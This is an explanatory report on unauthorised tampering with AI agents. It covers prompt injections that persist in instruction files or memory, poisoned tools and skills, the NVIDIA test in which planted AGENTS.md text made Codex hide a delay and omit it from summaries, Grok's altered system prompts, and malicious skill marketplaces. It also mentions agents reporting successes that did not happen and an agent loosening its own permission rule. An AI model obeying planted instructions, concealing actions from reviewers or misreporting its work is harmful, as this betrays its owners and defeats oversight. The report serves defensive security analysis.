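# Unauthorised changes to AI agents that control email, reports and robot arms

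## How an agent with email, reports and a robot arm is built

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model itself only takes in and produces text, but other software can act on that text to start a search, send a message or move a machine. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as a model that calls tools in a loop on a person's behalf. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to find recent emails about an event, summarise what happened and save the summary in a text file.

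Two existing products show how such an agent is built. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is an agent for programming work. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. Both act with whatever authority their owners give them, and an agent keeps that authority after someone changes its parts, even if the owner did not agree.

A hypothetical workshop with five staff cuts metal plates to order. It has one robot arm with a cutting spindle and one agent, which runs on a PC in the office. The agent answers customers' email, sends cutting jobs to the arm and writes a daily production report. The owner reads the report at six in the evening, and on most days she reads nothing else about the agent's work.

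### One order, from email to reply

The agent's day begins before any customer writes, when the harness (the ordinary code around the model) starts up. It reads its settings, the owner's standing instructions, a list of tools and some notes from earlier days. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this stage initialisation and describes it as setting the agent's trust boundaries for everything that follows.

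A customer emails to ask for twenty aluminium mounting plates, each 120 by 80 millimetres and four millimetres thick. The harness, which checks the inbox every five minutes, finds the email and copies it into the model's input. The input already contains the instructions, the tool list and the notes, one of which records that this customer likes rounded corners. The model uses all of this text to choose the next action.

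The agent first chooses to open a skill, an installable package of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. The workshop has one for cutting plates, with the feed rates for each metal. According to Agent Skills, the project that publishes the common format, an agent reads skills in three stages. At start-up it loads only each skill's name and description. It reads the full instructions when a task matches the description, and it runs scripts or opens further files as needed.

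Next the model produces a request to call a tool, which is a function available to the agent. This tool, "cut part", takes a drawing, a material and a quantity. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a model "can express the intent to call a tool", but a harness has to execute it. The harness checks the request against the owner's permission rules. She has allowed cutting jobs to run without asking her, so the harness allows the request.

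The "cut part" tool belongs to the workshop's arm server, which runs on the office PC. This is an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The server turns the request into a job for the robot controller, the separate computer that drives the arm's motors. Fifty minutes later the controller signals that the job is complete, and the server passes the result to the harness, which adds it to the model's input.

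The model now requests a file-writing tool to add a line to the day's report with the order, quantity, material and time. Then it requests "send email", and the customer receives a reply with a collection time. Its next output is plain text with no tool call, which is the condition for stopping in Anthropic's description of the loop. The model has made four requests over the whole order (the skill, the cut, the report line and the email) but has not executed any of them itself.

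The workshop is invented, but each of these connections exists. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw to a wheeled robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid robot through eight tools. *Nautilus* (2026) describes a shared interface that lets one family of agent skills work with Franka and xArm robot arms. These skills have the same format as those used by office agents. In *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that a skill used to draft an email one day may control a physical relay the next.

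### The parts and who can write to them

The table below lists the parts of the workshop agent, following Anthropic's glossary for Claude Code and OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*. Configuration means the files and settings from which an agent gets its instructions, tools, permissions and start-up commands. It has two rows because the model reads one part of it and the harness enforces the other.

| Part | What it decides | Where it sits | Who can normally write to it | When the agent reads it |
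|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The next action, the values in each tool call, the wording of emails and reports | The model provider's servers | The provider; the owner can select a different model in the settings | At every step |
| Harness | What text reaches the model, which calls run, when the loop ends | Program files on the office PC | Its developer, through updates; the PC's administrator | At start-up, then runs throughout |
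| Tool | Which actions exist and what values they accept | Inside the harness (file writing) or on an MCP server (email, arm) | The developer of the harness or server | Name at start-up; full description then or on demand; code at each call |
| MCP server | What a call to its tools really does, and how the tools are described to the model | Email: a remote service. Arm: a program on the office PC | Its publisher or operator; for the arm server, also the PC's administrator | Tool list at start-up and after a change; the server itself at each call |
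| Skill | How to carry out a task, step by step | A folder in the agent's workspace | The owner; the skill's publisher, through updates; the agent, if its file tools reach the folder | Name and description at start-up; the rest when a task matches |
| Configuration: instructions | What the model should aim for and avoid | Text files in the workspace | The owner; the agent, if its file tools reach them | At the start of every session |
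| Configuration: settings | Which model, servers and permissions apply, and which programs start | A settings file outside the workspace | The owner and the PC's administrator | At start-up; permissions again at each call |
| Memory | Which facts and habits carry over from earlier days | Text files in the workspace | The agent and the owner | Main notes at the start of a session; older ones on demand |
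| Credential | Which outside systems accept the agent's requests, and for what | A credential store outside the workspace | The service that issues it; the owner and the administrator | When the harness or a server attaches it to a request |

Sources disagree about how much the model and the harness each matter. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a new model gives "a different flavour of the same system", while a new harness gives a different system. The robot experiments of Cardenas and colleagues suggest that the model matters more than this. They kept the tools, prompts and speed limits constant and compared four models from different developers. Some prompts invited the robot to break its limits, for instance by going as fast as it could. The rate at which the models proposed forbidden actions differed by a factor of up to 4.8. Swapping models required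 changing only one configuration parameter, so in the workshop a single line in the settings file determines which model reads the customers' email. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) gives a reason to consider the model and harness together, since developers now train leading models with particular harnesses in the loop, and the harness becomes part of how the agent behaves.

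*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for a harness. It must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation; give the model an interface to its surroundings; manage what enters the model's input; and include at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The last condition explains the two configuration rows. The model may or may not follow an instruction such as "Never promise delivery in under three days", but the harness applies a setting, such as a permission rule that blocks a tool, whatever the model produces. Instructions and settings can look alike. For example, the "Tools" section of OpenClaw's main instruction file gives the model guidance but has no effect on which tools are available.

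MCP servers put text in front of the model that the owner did not write. Each server supplies a name, a description and a list of accepted values for every tool. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list of tools to change over time, and a server can notify the harness when it does. It also requires clients (the part of the harness that talks to a server) to treat a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Christodorescu and colleagues class tool descriptions and skills together as instructions that come from outside, and compare them to a program that loads new code while it runs. They acknowledge that an agent needs them, since it learns to use a tool by reading the description. MCP is very widely used. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month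 of its main software kits, though this counts downloads rather than users.

The agent appears several times in the fourth column of the table. For memory this is deliberate, because a model retains nothing between calls and the agent has to save anything it will need later to a file. Claude Code keeps an index of such notes and, according to Anthropic, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of it at the start of every session. A sentence the agent writes in the index can therefore be part of the model's input in every later session until someone deletes it or it falls outside that range.

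For the other rows, the agent's reach depends on how the owner has set it up. OpenClaw warns that its workspace is only the default folder for file tools. Unless the owner turns on sandboxing, which confines the tools to a closed-off area, a full file path can take them outside the workspace to other files on the computer, including the settings file. Claude Code partly addresses this for organisations through managed settings, which an administrator controls and which user and project settings cannot override. A five-person workshop with no IT department may well have no managed settings.

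### Integrity and authority

Each of these parts has integrity if it is as its owner left it. Deng and colleagues use the word more narrowly, to mean keeping the owner's directions separate from untrusted outside data so that the agent's actions stay in line with what the owner intended. The broader sense suits the table better because it applies to every row. For example, a settings file has integrity if it matches the version the owner saved.

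Memory is the hardest part to fit to the definition, because the owner expects it to change daily. For memory, "as its owner left it" has to include changes of the kind she allowed. The model is hard to check because it runs on the provider's machines, where the workshop cannot inspect it. Its behaviour is not conclusive either, because, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, the same input can yield different outputs. Neither an odd email to a customer nor a week of normal ones proves whether anyone has tampered with the agent.

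The agent's authority is what other people and machines will do at its request. The mail service will send messages in the workshop's name, the controller will start the spindle, and customers will turn up on Thursday because an email gave that as the collection day. The machines respond because the agent has a credential (a password, key or token) that lets it act on another system.

When the agent runs "send email", the mail service sends the message if the token is valid and covers sending. The request doesn't show what the agent's instructions contained, which skills it had read, or whether its settings file was the one the owner saved. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) deliberately withholds this information. According to its architecture description, the full conversation stays with the host (the application that runs the agent), and each server receives only the context it needs. This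 keeps the customers' correspondence from servers that don't need it, but it also means that an intact agent and an altered one can send identical requests.

The robot controller is one step further away. The arm server logs in to it with its own credential and sends a well-formed job. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a shared tool server of this kind as a classic "confused deputy", a program that can end up using its authority for a caller who has none. The foundation advises checking the caller's identity on every call, because a valid reference number in a request does not show that the sender is allowed to use it. In the workshop, this check would catch a stranger on the network but not the workshop's own agent after a change to its instructions, since the caller's identity would still be correct.

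Zhan and colleagues tested language models in charge of a door lock, though the models' commands did not reach a real lock. Another agent asked the models to open the door when the stored state of the home did not permit it. Across six model configurations, they opened it in 87% of 720 such episodes. When the skill included a one-line rule to confirm first that the resident was at home, the figure was 91%. These models were of modest size and ran on local hardware, and the strongest current ones might refuse more often. The failure lay in who had caused the door-opening script to run, since the script itself worked correctly every time.

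Combining tools also increases an agent's authority. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) notes in a post on tool annotations that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, and concludes that risk belongs to the session rather than to any single server. An inbox that anyone can write to is ordinary, and so is a robot arm that accepts jobs from the office PC, but the workshop has connected them through one model, so an outsider's email could affect what the arm does.

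### The report as the owner's view

The workshop uses the daily report to order metal and bill customers, and the report is also the owner's main way of seeing what the agent did. The model that does the work described in the report also writes it, from the same input and with the same tools.

Even without tampering, agents that meet an obstacle sometimes report a success that did not happen. De Macedo considers a politely worded instruction against this the weakest control, and recommends using ordinary code to compare the agent's claim with what actually happened. Without this check, if the arm stopped after twelve plates but the report lists twenty, the owner would learn of the error from the customer.

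Claude Code stores a transcript of each session, which is fuller than any summary, but by default the file sits on the same computer as the agent. Cardenas and colleagues went further with their robots. Their software runs outside the model and writes every proposed action to an append-only log before deciding whether to allow it, so refused actions are recorded too. The workshop has nothing as thorough, but it does have the mail service's sent folder, the controller's job counter and the stack of aluminium by the door, none of which depends on the model's account of the day.

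## What counts as unauthorised rewiring

The workshop's agent is never quite the same from one week to the next. Its notes grow, its harness installs updates, and the owner rewrites its instructions when a customer complains. A change to the agent counts as unauthorised rewiring only if it passes three tests:

1. Change: some part of the agent is different, whether code, configuration, tools, memory or model.
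2. Duration: the difference outlasts the task in which it arose.
3. Authorisation: the owner had not authorised the person behind the change to make it.

The list does not include motive or damage, so an employee who secretly improves the agent has rewired it, and so has an intruder whose planted instruction never takes effect. Permission applies to a particular change. Someone with a key to the office and a password for the PC is still a third party when they make a change the owner did not ask for.

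MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue called ATLAS of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The entry closest to unauthorised rewiring is *Modify AI Agent Configuration* (AML.T0081), which covers changes to an agent's standing instructions, sources of knowledge and tool settings. Such a change persists after an agent stops running, and it affects every agent that shares the configuration files. If the workshop's owner set up a second agent for bookkeeping from the same settings, that agent would start with the intruder's change. An attacker may also switch off the setting that makes an agent wait for human approval, which lets the agent carry out actions that it could previously only propose.

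ATLAS covers other parts of the agent in separate entries. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers a harmless tool that an attacker alters after the agent has begun to use it, and *AI Agent Context Poisoning* includes instructions or preferences that an attacker gets into the agent's memory. Separate entries suit defenders because they have to look in different places for each attack. The entries define these attacks but do not show how common they are.

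### Four conditions for carrying out what the user meant

Another approach starts from what the agent does. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare an agent to a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. A secure agent should carry out what its user meant, just as a correct compiler preserves the meaning of the code. They divide this requirement into four conditions, all of which must hold.

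| Condition | What it requires | Example from Qu and colleagues | How it could fail in the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool integrity | Each skill, plug-in or script does only what its documentation declares | An image-making skill also reads the user's login key and sends it to a remote server | "Cut part" cuts the plates and also sends the customer's drawing to a stranger |
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an instruction from an authenticated user | An agent that should summarise an email obeys a line in it and forwards the user's files | A line in an order email gets the agent to send out the price list |
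| Data flow integrity | Sensitive data goes only to permitted destinations | Secret values from a settings file end up in a report to a teammate | One customer's drawing goes out with another customer's quote |
| Judgment integrity | Irrelevant text does not sway the agent's decisions | Self-praise in a research paper earns it a better review | Boasts in a metal supplier's brochure move it up the agent's ranking |

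Qu and colleagues give the judgment condition as a formula. Let q be the user's request, d the outside material the agent must read, and J(q, d) the agent's decision. If someone adds text δ that has no bearing on the right answer, the decision should stay the same:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

When the workshop's agent compares two offers for aluminium sheet, a sentence in one offer about how highly engineers regard the supplier should not change the ranking. No current technique guarantees this, because the agent has to read the offers to compare them.

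Qu and colleagues argue that the four conditions are together sufficient. At each step an agent reasons, constructs a tool call or executes one. Outside text can distort the reasoning, lead the agent to choose the wrong tool, or put the wrong data into the call, and the tool itself can do something undeclared. Each of these failures violates one condition. But the argument works only if the harness that connects the steps is intact. They trace every threat to untrusted data or untrusted tools, which leaves out a person who edits the settings file.

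*Beyond Handcrafted Security* (Ruan, Li and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the attacker cannot modify the model or the harness. It tests agents with contaminated memories and poisoned skills, but the contamination is in place from the start. Such results help predict what a rewired agent will do, but they don't show how hard it is to rewire one.

### Prompt injection

The agent in the table that forwards the user's files has not been changed. It followed a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in material an agent reads while working. When the next email arrives, the agent's settings and memory are the same as before. MITRE's ATLAS has a separate entry for this kind of planted content, *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, which covers malicious content that an attacker leaves where an agent's tools will retrieve it.

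The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says agents can be hijacked because they combine trusted instructions and outside data in a single input. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an October 2024 model that had resisted known attacks better than most. The agent worked in simulated settings such as an office and a bank. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks specifically for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks held back during development.

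Attackers also succeeded more often when they could try repeatedly. CAISI tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

That model is now long out of date, and newer ones do better. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also hid it from the user. The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, and their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that every model was successfully attacked at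 least once. Unlike a stranger writing to the workshop, the contestants could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

By the autumn of 2026, the competition's attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, as Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. The Google DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker from sixteen AI agents that shared notes and could try up to 320 injections per scenario. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted in 87 of 100 scenarios over the first 150 tries and in 66 over the full run. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, whose developers publish the models for anyone to run, each resisted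 in one scenario.

Those figures probably overstate the danger to a well-defended agent. The team had switched off Google's defences outside the model, and the attacker's goals were random, harmless tool calls, which look less suspicious than a request to steal files. The results also depended heavily on the attacker's ability. When weaker Gemini models wrote the injections, all or nearly all of them failed against Argon over 150 tries. Still, injection remains a problem across the models people use. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families, an AI judge rated 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, and a rule-based check flagged 15.4%.

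### How an email becomes rewiring

Suppose an injection gets through to the workshop's agent. If it makes the agent email a price list to a competitor, the agent's involvement ends once the email is sent. But if the agent can write to its own configuration, the injection could also change how it behaves afterwards.

The hidden text now contains a new standing instruction, for example to send a copy of every aluminium quote to an additional address. The agent saves this line in its instruction file with the same file tool it uses for the daily report. The owner may delete the email that afternoon, but the harness still loads the instruction file the next morning. The model then receives the stranger's line together with everything the owner wrote, so the attacker does not need to get another injection past the model.

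MITRE's *AI Agent*, an ATLAS entry on attackers who control a victim's system through the victim's own agent, describes the same progression. The attacker first alters the agent's behaviour with an injection, then changes its configuration or memory to keep control of it. Memory may be an easier target than configuration because it changes every day.

The agent made the edit itself, using permissions the owner had given it, so a record of file changes would show only the agent's activity. But whether the edit was authorised depends on the person behind it. That person was the sender of the email, and the owner never authorised him to write her agent's instructions.

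Some of an agent's edits to itself involve no such person. The notes about customers' preferences are an authorised change, since the owner wants the agent to keep them. Owners can also authorise much larger changes. Ruan and colleagues built a system in which a language model studies an agent's security failures and rewrites the protective parts of its harness. In their tests, it cut the success rate of attacks through poisoned skills to 10.2%. An owner who installs such a system has authorised it to alter the harness.

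A harder case to classify is an agent that, without outside prompting, loosens one of its own permission rules because the rule stopped a cutting job. The change lasts and the owner did not allow it, but no third party is involved, so it is a malfunction and falls outside the definition. The owner would still have to find and reverse it in much the same way.

### Stolen credentials and owners' mistakes

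A thief can use the agent's authority without changing the agent. According to MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration*, people often keep the keys to outside services in poorly protected configuration files for convenience, and anyone who can read the files may obtain working keys. For example, someone could copy the workshop's mail token and send messages from their own laptop.

A copied token and a rewired agent need different repairs. The owner has to cancel a copied token with the mail service, because restoring the agent's files leaves the copy working. If someone has rewired the agent, a new token is not enough, because the altered agent will use it too.

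An owner's mistake does not count as unauthorised rewiring. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted replies containing Nazi references on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed a 7 July update to code that the bot relied on. If so, xAI changed its own product and got behaviour it did not want. The effect on users was no milder because xAI had made the change itself, which is a reason to leave harm out of the definition.

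### Hard cases

A software update can be genuine and still be unauthorised. Suppose the publisher of the workshop's email server releases a new version, under its own name and through its usual channel, that sends the publisher a hidden copy of every outgoing message. (The publisher of postmark-mcp, an email package for agents, did this in 2025.) The owner allows the publisher to update the server, but she agreed only to updates to a tool that sends her email to her customers. The change also fails the tool condition of Qu and colleagues, which holds a component to its declared interface and documented behaviour, because the publisher declared no copying. The publisher is a third party for this change. The author of a skill that already contains hidden code when the owner installs it is also a third party.

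The answer is less clear if the publisher did mention the copying near the end of the release notes and the office PC installed the update overnight. An owner who accepts updates without reading the notes has arguably authorised the change.

Contractors raise a similar problem. The owner hires one to tidy the layout of the daily report. While changing the settings, he adds his own address to the recipients so that he can check his work, and he never removes it. She authorised only the new layout, so adding the recipient is rewiring, whatever his reason. It is harder to say what she authorised when the job is vague. If she had asked him to make the agent cheaper to run and he had switched it to a smaller model, she could hardly call the switch unauthorised, even if she later regretted it. A written description of the job would settle more of these disputes than a more precise definition of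 rewiring.

A change to a remotely hosted tool may leave no trace in the workshop. The email server runs on its operator's machines, so if the operator or an intruder there alters what "send email" does, an owner who compares the files on her office PC with a saved copy will find no difference. An MCP server can send a notice when its list of tools changes, but this may not help her either, since the operator can replace a tool's code while keeping its name and description. The change still passes the change test, which concerns the parts of the agent, because the email tool is one of those parts wherever it runs. MITRE likewise counts tools that an agent reaches through MCP.

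In the best-known real case, somebody inside the company that runs Grok altered the system prompt (the standing instructions) of the Grok bot that answers users on X. The change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The bot began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* gives the examples of questions about a baseball player's salary and a streaming service's name changes.

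xAI published a statement the next day, and VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces it. The company called the change "an unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in violation of its policies and values. Whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not alter them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

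If the statement is accurate, the change passes all three tests. A system prompt is configuration, and this one affected replies to many users before xAI reversed it. The owner is a company, and the person responsible evidently had the technical access to edit the prompt but not the approval that the company's procedure required. Newsday (2025) attributes the change to an employee, but xAI named nobody and gave no technical details. A reply from Grok blamed a "rogue employee", but this is poor evidence because a language model does not observe who edits its prompt.

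Everything known about the authorisation comes from xAI, and any company has a motive to disown an embarrassing change afterwards. The test is of little use unless the rule existed before the change, as xAI says its review process did. Outsiders can check some of xAI's account against the published prompts, but not all of it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found that the published history lacked a line xAI blamed for the July failure.

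Something similar had happened in February 2025, when Grok briefly left out sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin, quoted by Willison, said an employee had pushed a change "that they thought would help" without asking anyone for confirmation. This also counts as rewiring under the three tests, even though the employee meant well.

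### What write access is worth

An outsider who wants to misuse the workshop's agent could try to steal its credentials or deceive it afresh each day. Changing the agent may be a better investment, for reasons that fit into a short argument:

1. The agent acts with its owner's authority.
2. Its code and configuration decide how it uses that authority.
3. The systems that receive its requests cannot see whether anyone has changed it.
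4. Therefore, write access to the agent is worth the agent's authority.

The workshop's agent fits all three premises. But the third describes how people currently build these systems, and a service that required proof of which software was making the request would weaken the argument.

The conclusion is best read as an upper limit on the control an intruder can gain. Some parts of the agent give an intruder much less control than others. A false note in memory may influence the model or have no effect, whereas someone who replaces the arm server's code can decide what every cutting job contains. No change to the agent can override a speed limit that the robot controller enforces by itself.

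Rewiring an agent can give a person authority that the agent has never used. Suppose the owner lets the agent order metal but requires her approval for anything above 500 euros. The supplier would accept a larger order from the agent, and only a setting on the office PC prevents one. A person who can edit that setting can make the agent place larger orders without her approval.

### Would the model refuse?

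If an intruder rewires an agent by adding text to its instructions, skills or memory, the model has to read that text and can decline to act on it. A capable model may well reject a suspicious instruction, and the results for Gemini 4 Argon suggest that the best models are getting better at this.

This protection disappears when someone changes the tool. If the workshop's "send email" tool has been altered so that it also sends a copy of each message to a stranger, the model still writes an ordinary reply, addresses it correctly and requests the usual tool. It has no reason to refuse, because nothing in its input is objectionable. Qu and colleagues note that a correctly selected tool call can still invoke a malicious skill. They reviewed eleven defences for agents and found that the six general-purpose ones did not address tool integrity, because they assumed that tools were trustworthy.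 The five designed for OpenClaw partly addressed it.

An intruder who controls the harness can also alter a tool call after the model produces it, and one who controls the settings can replace a cautious model with a more compliant one.

Figures on injected emails may understate the risk of unauthorised changes, even changes to text. Agents are supposed to distrust instructions in an email and follow those in their own configuration, so they are probably more likely to obey the same sentence in an instruction file. In 2025, an NVIDIA team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses tried this on a programming agent.

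### Does an attacker who can already run code gain anything?

NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of OpenAI's Codex agent. Like similar products, Codex looks in a project for a file named AGENTS.md, which holds the project's instructions and conventions, and treats its contents as trusted. The simulated project in the test was a tiny program that printed a greeting. It depended on a software library containing hidden code, which the NVIDIA team had written for the test.

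In the simulation, a developer asked Codex to change the wording of the greeting. Codex started the task in a new, isolated environment where the agent had no internet access. Building the program there ran the library. The hidden code checked whether it was running inside Codex, so that it would stay inactive on an ordinary developer's computer, and then wrote its own AGENTS.md file.

The planted instructions told Codex to put them ahead of anything the user had asked for. Codex was to add a five-minute pause at the start of the program, leave the requested edit undone, and not mention the pause in its reports. Codex complied. It also added a code comment asking AI summarisers to ignore the pause, and the summary of the proposed change left it out. In NVIDIA's account, the altered program still prints the old greeting, so the developer would have received a summary of the edit she had requested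 even though Codex had not made it.

For the duration test, the lasting change is in the library rather than in the instruction file it plants. Codex begins each task in a new environment, so the file may not survive from one task to the next. The library does survive, as part of the project, and can write the file again each time it runs inside Codex. An owner who deleted only the file would therefore not fix the problem.

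NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. On 24 July OpenAI asked what the attack added to the ordinary risk of a malicious library, and whether a reviewer would see the pause in the line-by-line comparison of old and new code. NVIDIA replied four days later that manual review of such comparisons has limits, and that attackers could use AI to adapt their methods. On 19 August OpenAI concluded that the attack did not add significantly to the risk of a compromised library, and said it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment", because the attacker must already be able to run code, but still says that agents add to the risk in a new way.

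OpenAI's reply is convincing for the case it addressed. A library that runs inside the program can pause it directly, without an agent. The agent only helped hide this, by putting a plausible summary where a busy reviewer looks first.

In other settings the answer depends on how much more the agent can do than the attacker's code. Malicious code with administrator's rights on the workshop's PC could take the credentials and send emails or cutting jobs by itself, and rewiring the agent would mainly help disguise them as normal work. Code that can write only to the agent's workspace cannot reach the mail token or the arm server's login, which are outside that folder. But it can add a line to the instruction file, and the agent that reads the line can use both the token and the login. The sender of an injected email cannot run any code on the PC, so OpenAI's objection does not apply to him.

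## Who changes agents and how they get in

The owner, whoever administers the PC, and the companies whose software she has installed can all legitimately change the workshop's agent. Anyone else has to take over one of those roles or pretend to hold it. Someone with legitimate access can also make changes beyond what the owner agreed to. The table lists six kinds of people who could make an unauthorised change.

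| Who | Part they reach | Access they need | What the owner would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a tool | The skill or MCP server the owner installed | None beyond her installation and updates | An ordinary update under the usual name, as with postmark-mcp |
| Impostor | A look-alike skill, server or package that becomes part of the agent | A marketplace account, and an owner who picks the wrong item | A product with good documentation, which may even work |
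| Thief of publishing credentials | The harness, a server, or any package they depend on | A publisher's password or token | A genuine-looking release from the real publisher, perhaps withdrawn hours later |
| Insider or contractor | Instructions, settings, skills and shared project files | An account or folder they already use for their work | An edit by someone she knows, if she looks |
| Operator of a remote tool server | What the tool does and how its description reads | Control of their own server | Nothing on the office PC; at most a notice that the tool list has changed |
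| Person at the machine | Any file the logged-in account can write to, including settings | An unlocked screen or a password | A changed file, while the agent may behave as before |

The table excludes people who send prompt injections because they have no access of their own. They rely on the agent's permission to write to its own files.

Most published cases involve impostors or people who stole publishing credentials, partly because researchers look in public registries, where anyone can study a malicious package. Outsiders can't see when someone edits a settings file on an unattended PC, so the shortage of published cases about contractors and office intruders is weak evidence that they rarely change agents.

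### Skill marketplaces

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw skills. In early 2026 anyone with a week-old account on the code-hosting site GitHub could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc*, by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. The first malicious skill Antiy found dates from 27 January. Seven uploaders added 386 more on 31 January.

Koi, a security company that audited the marketplace, describes how most of these skills worked. They posed as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers or updaters. Their documentation looked professional and included a "Prerequisites" section with instructions to install a helper program first. The Windows version came in a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners cannot inspect. The program stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

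In these cases the skill was mainly bait, and the person installed the malicious program by following its instructions. Six other skills in the audit used different methods. Two did their advertised jobs but contained a back door that gave a stranger control of the computer. Another was presented as a weather tool and sent out the file in which OpenClaw kept its keys to outside services. The workshop's owner has no use for a cryptocurrency tracker, but she could well have searched for a skill that connects an agent to Gmail, Google's calendar or similar office tools, as seventeen of the skills claimed to do.

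Once installed, a malicious skill can do harm without a further break-in. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* that skills run with the user's privileges and reach community registries with minimal vetting. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, adds that a malicious skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions. In the workshop, those sessions would include the one for the mail account.

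Published counts of ClawHub's malicious skills range from dozens to more than a thousand, mostly because they count different things. Koi checked every skill on the marketplace at about the start of February and judged 341 of 2,857 malicious, or 12%. On 5 February, Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages over the registry's whole history, including those that ClawHub had already removed. Most of the 1,184 were not among the 3,498 skills that remained after the removals, so the two figures do not mean that a third of the marketplace was malicious.

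The counts also depend on the date. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, more than double its earlier count, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The malicious share had fallen to about 8%, or less if the 824 includes skills that had been removed. OpenSourceMalware found 28 skills published from 27 to 29 January and 386 published from 31 January to 2 February. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) gives a figure of more than 230, which covers both GitHub and ClawHub up to 1 February.

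Some counts also mix flawed skills with malicious ones. Snyk (2026) announced 1,467 "malicious payloads" in its headline, but this was the number of skills with any security flaw, out of 3,984. Snyk confirmed 76 as malicious. A badly written skill can leave an agent open to attack even if its author meant no harm, so the larger number can help someone decide what to install but is a poor measure of how many attackers there were.

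There may have been very few attackers. Koi attributed 335 of its original 341 packages to what appeared to be a single campaign, and two of the twelve accounts in Antiy's list uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages. None of these counts measures the number of victims. One uploader's 60 packages were downloaded 14,285 times in total, but a download did no damage if the user ignored the "prerequisite".

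### Skills that turned malicious later

The skills on ClawHub were mostly malicious from the start, but in July 2026 an attacker began with clean skills on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign day by day.

On 2 July someone using the name Karli registered a web address that misspelled Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied all the tool's code under a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's own skills, unchanged. By 5 July these had appeared on skills.sh, where one showed 2,264 installs. Karli altered other code in the copy the next day but left the skills' instructions alone until 11 July, when a new setup document appeared in seven places. It described Karli's copy as the only supported version of Paperclip and instructed agents to download and run a program from Karli's server.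 The program collected keys and passwords from more than a hundred possible locations on the computer.

The main skill files still described legitimate work. An agent opens a skill's other files only when it needs them, so it would read the setup document only if Paperclip was missing or not running. Someone who inspected only the main file, or who inspected the whole skill on 5 July, would have found nothing wrong. The skills kept their names and install counts when their contents changed.

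On the day of the change, one of the skills was eighth on the registry's trending list. By early August, the family's install counters added up to more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs warns that this is not a count of separate users, because it combines the counters of skills that referred to one another. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* repeats the warning, but the counters cannot support its headline's claim about victims, and nobody knows how many people the campaign affected.

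Karli also published two ordinary software packages containing the same kind of data-stealing code on PyPI, the main public registry for the Python programming language. Defenders spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. This comparison covers only one attacker and two registries, but it suggests defenders were watching packages much more closely than skills. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within twelve hours of hearing from Zenity Labs, although copies remained on users' computers and in other collections.

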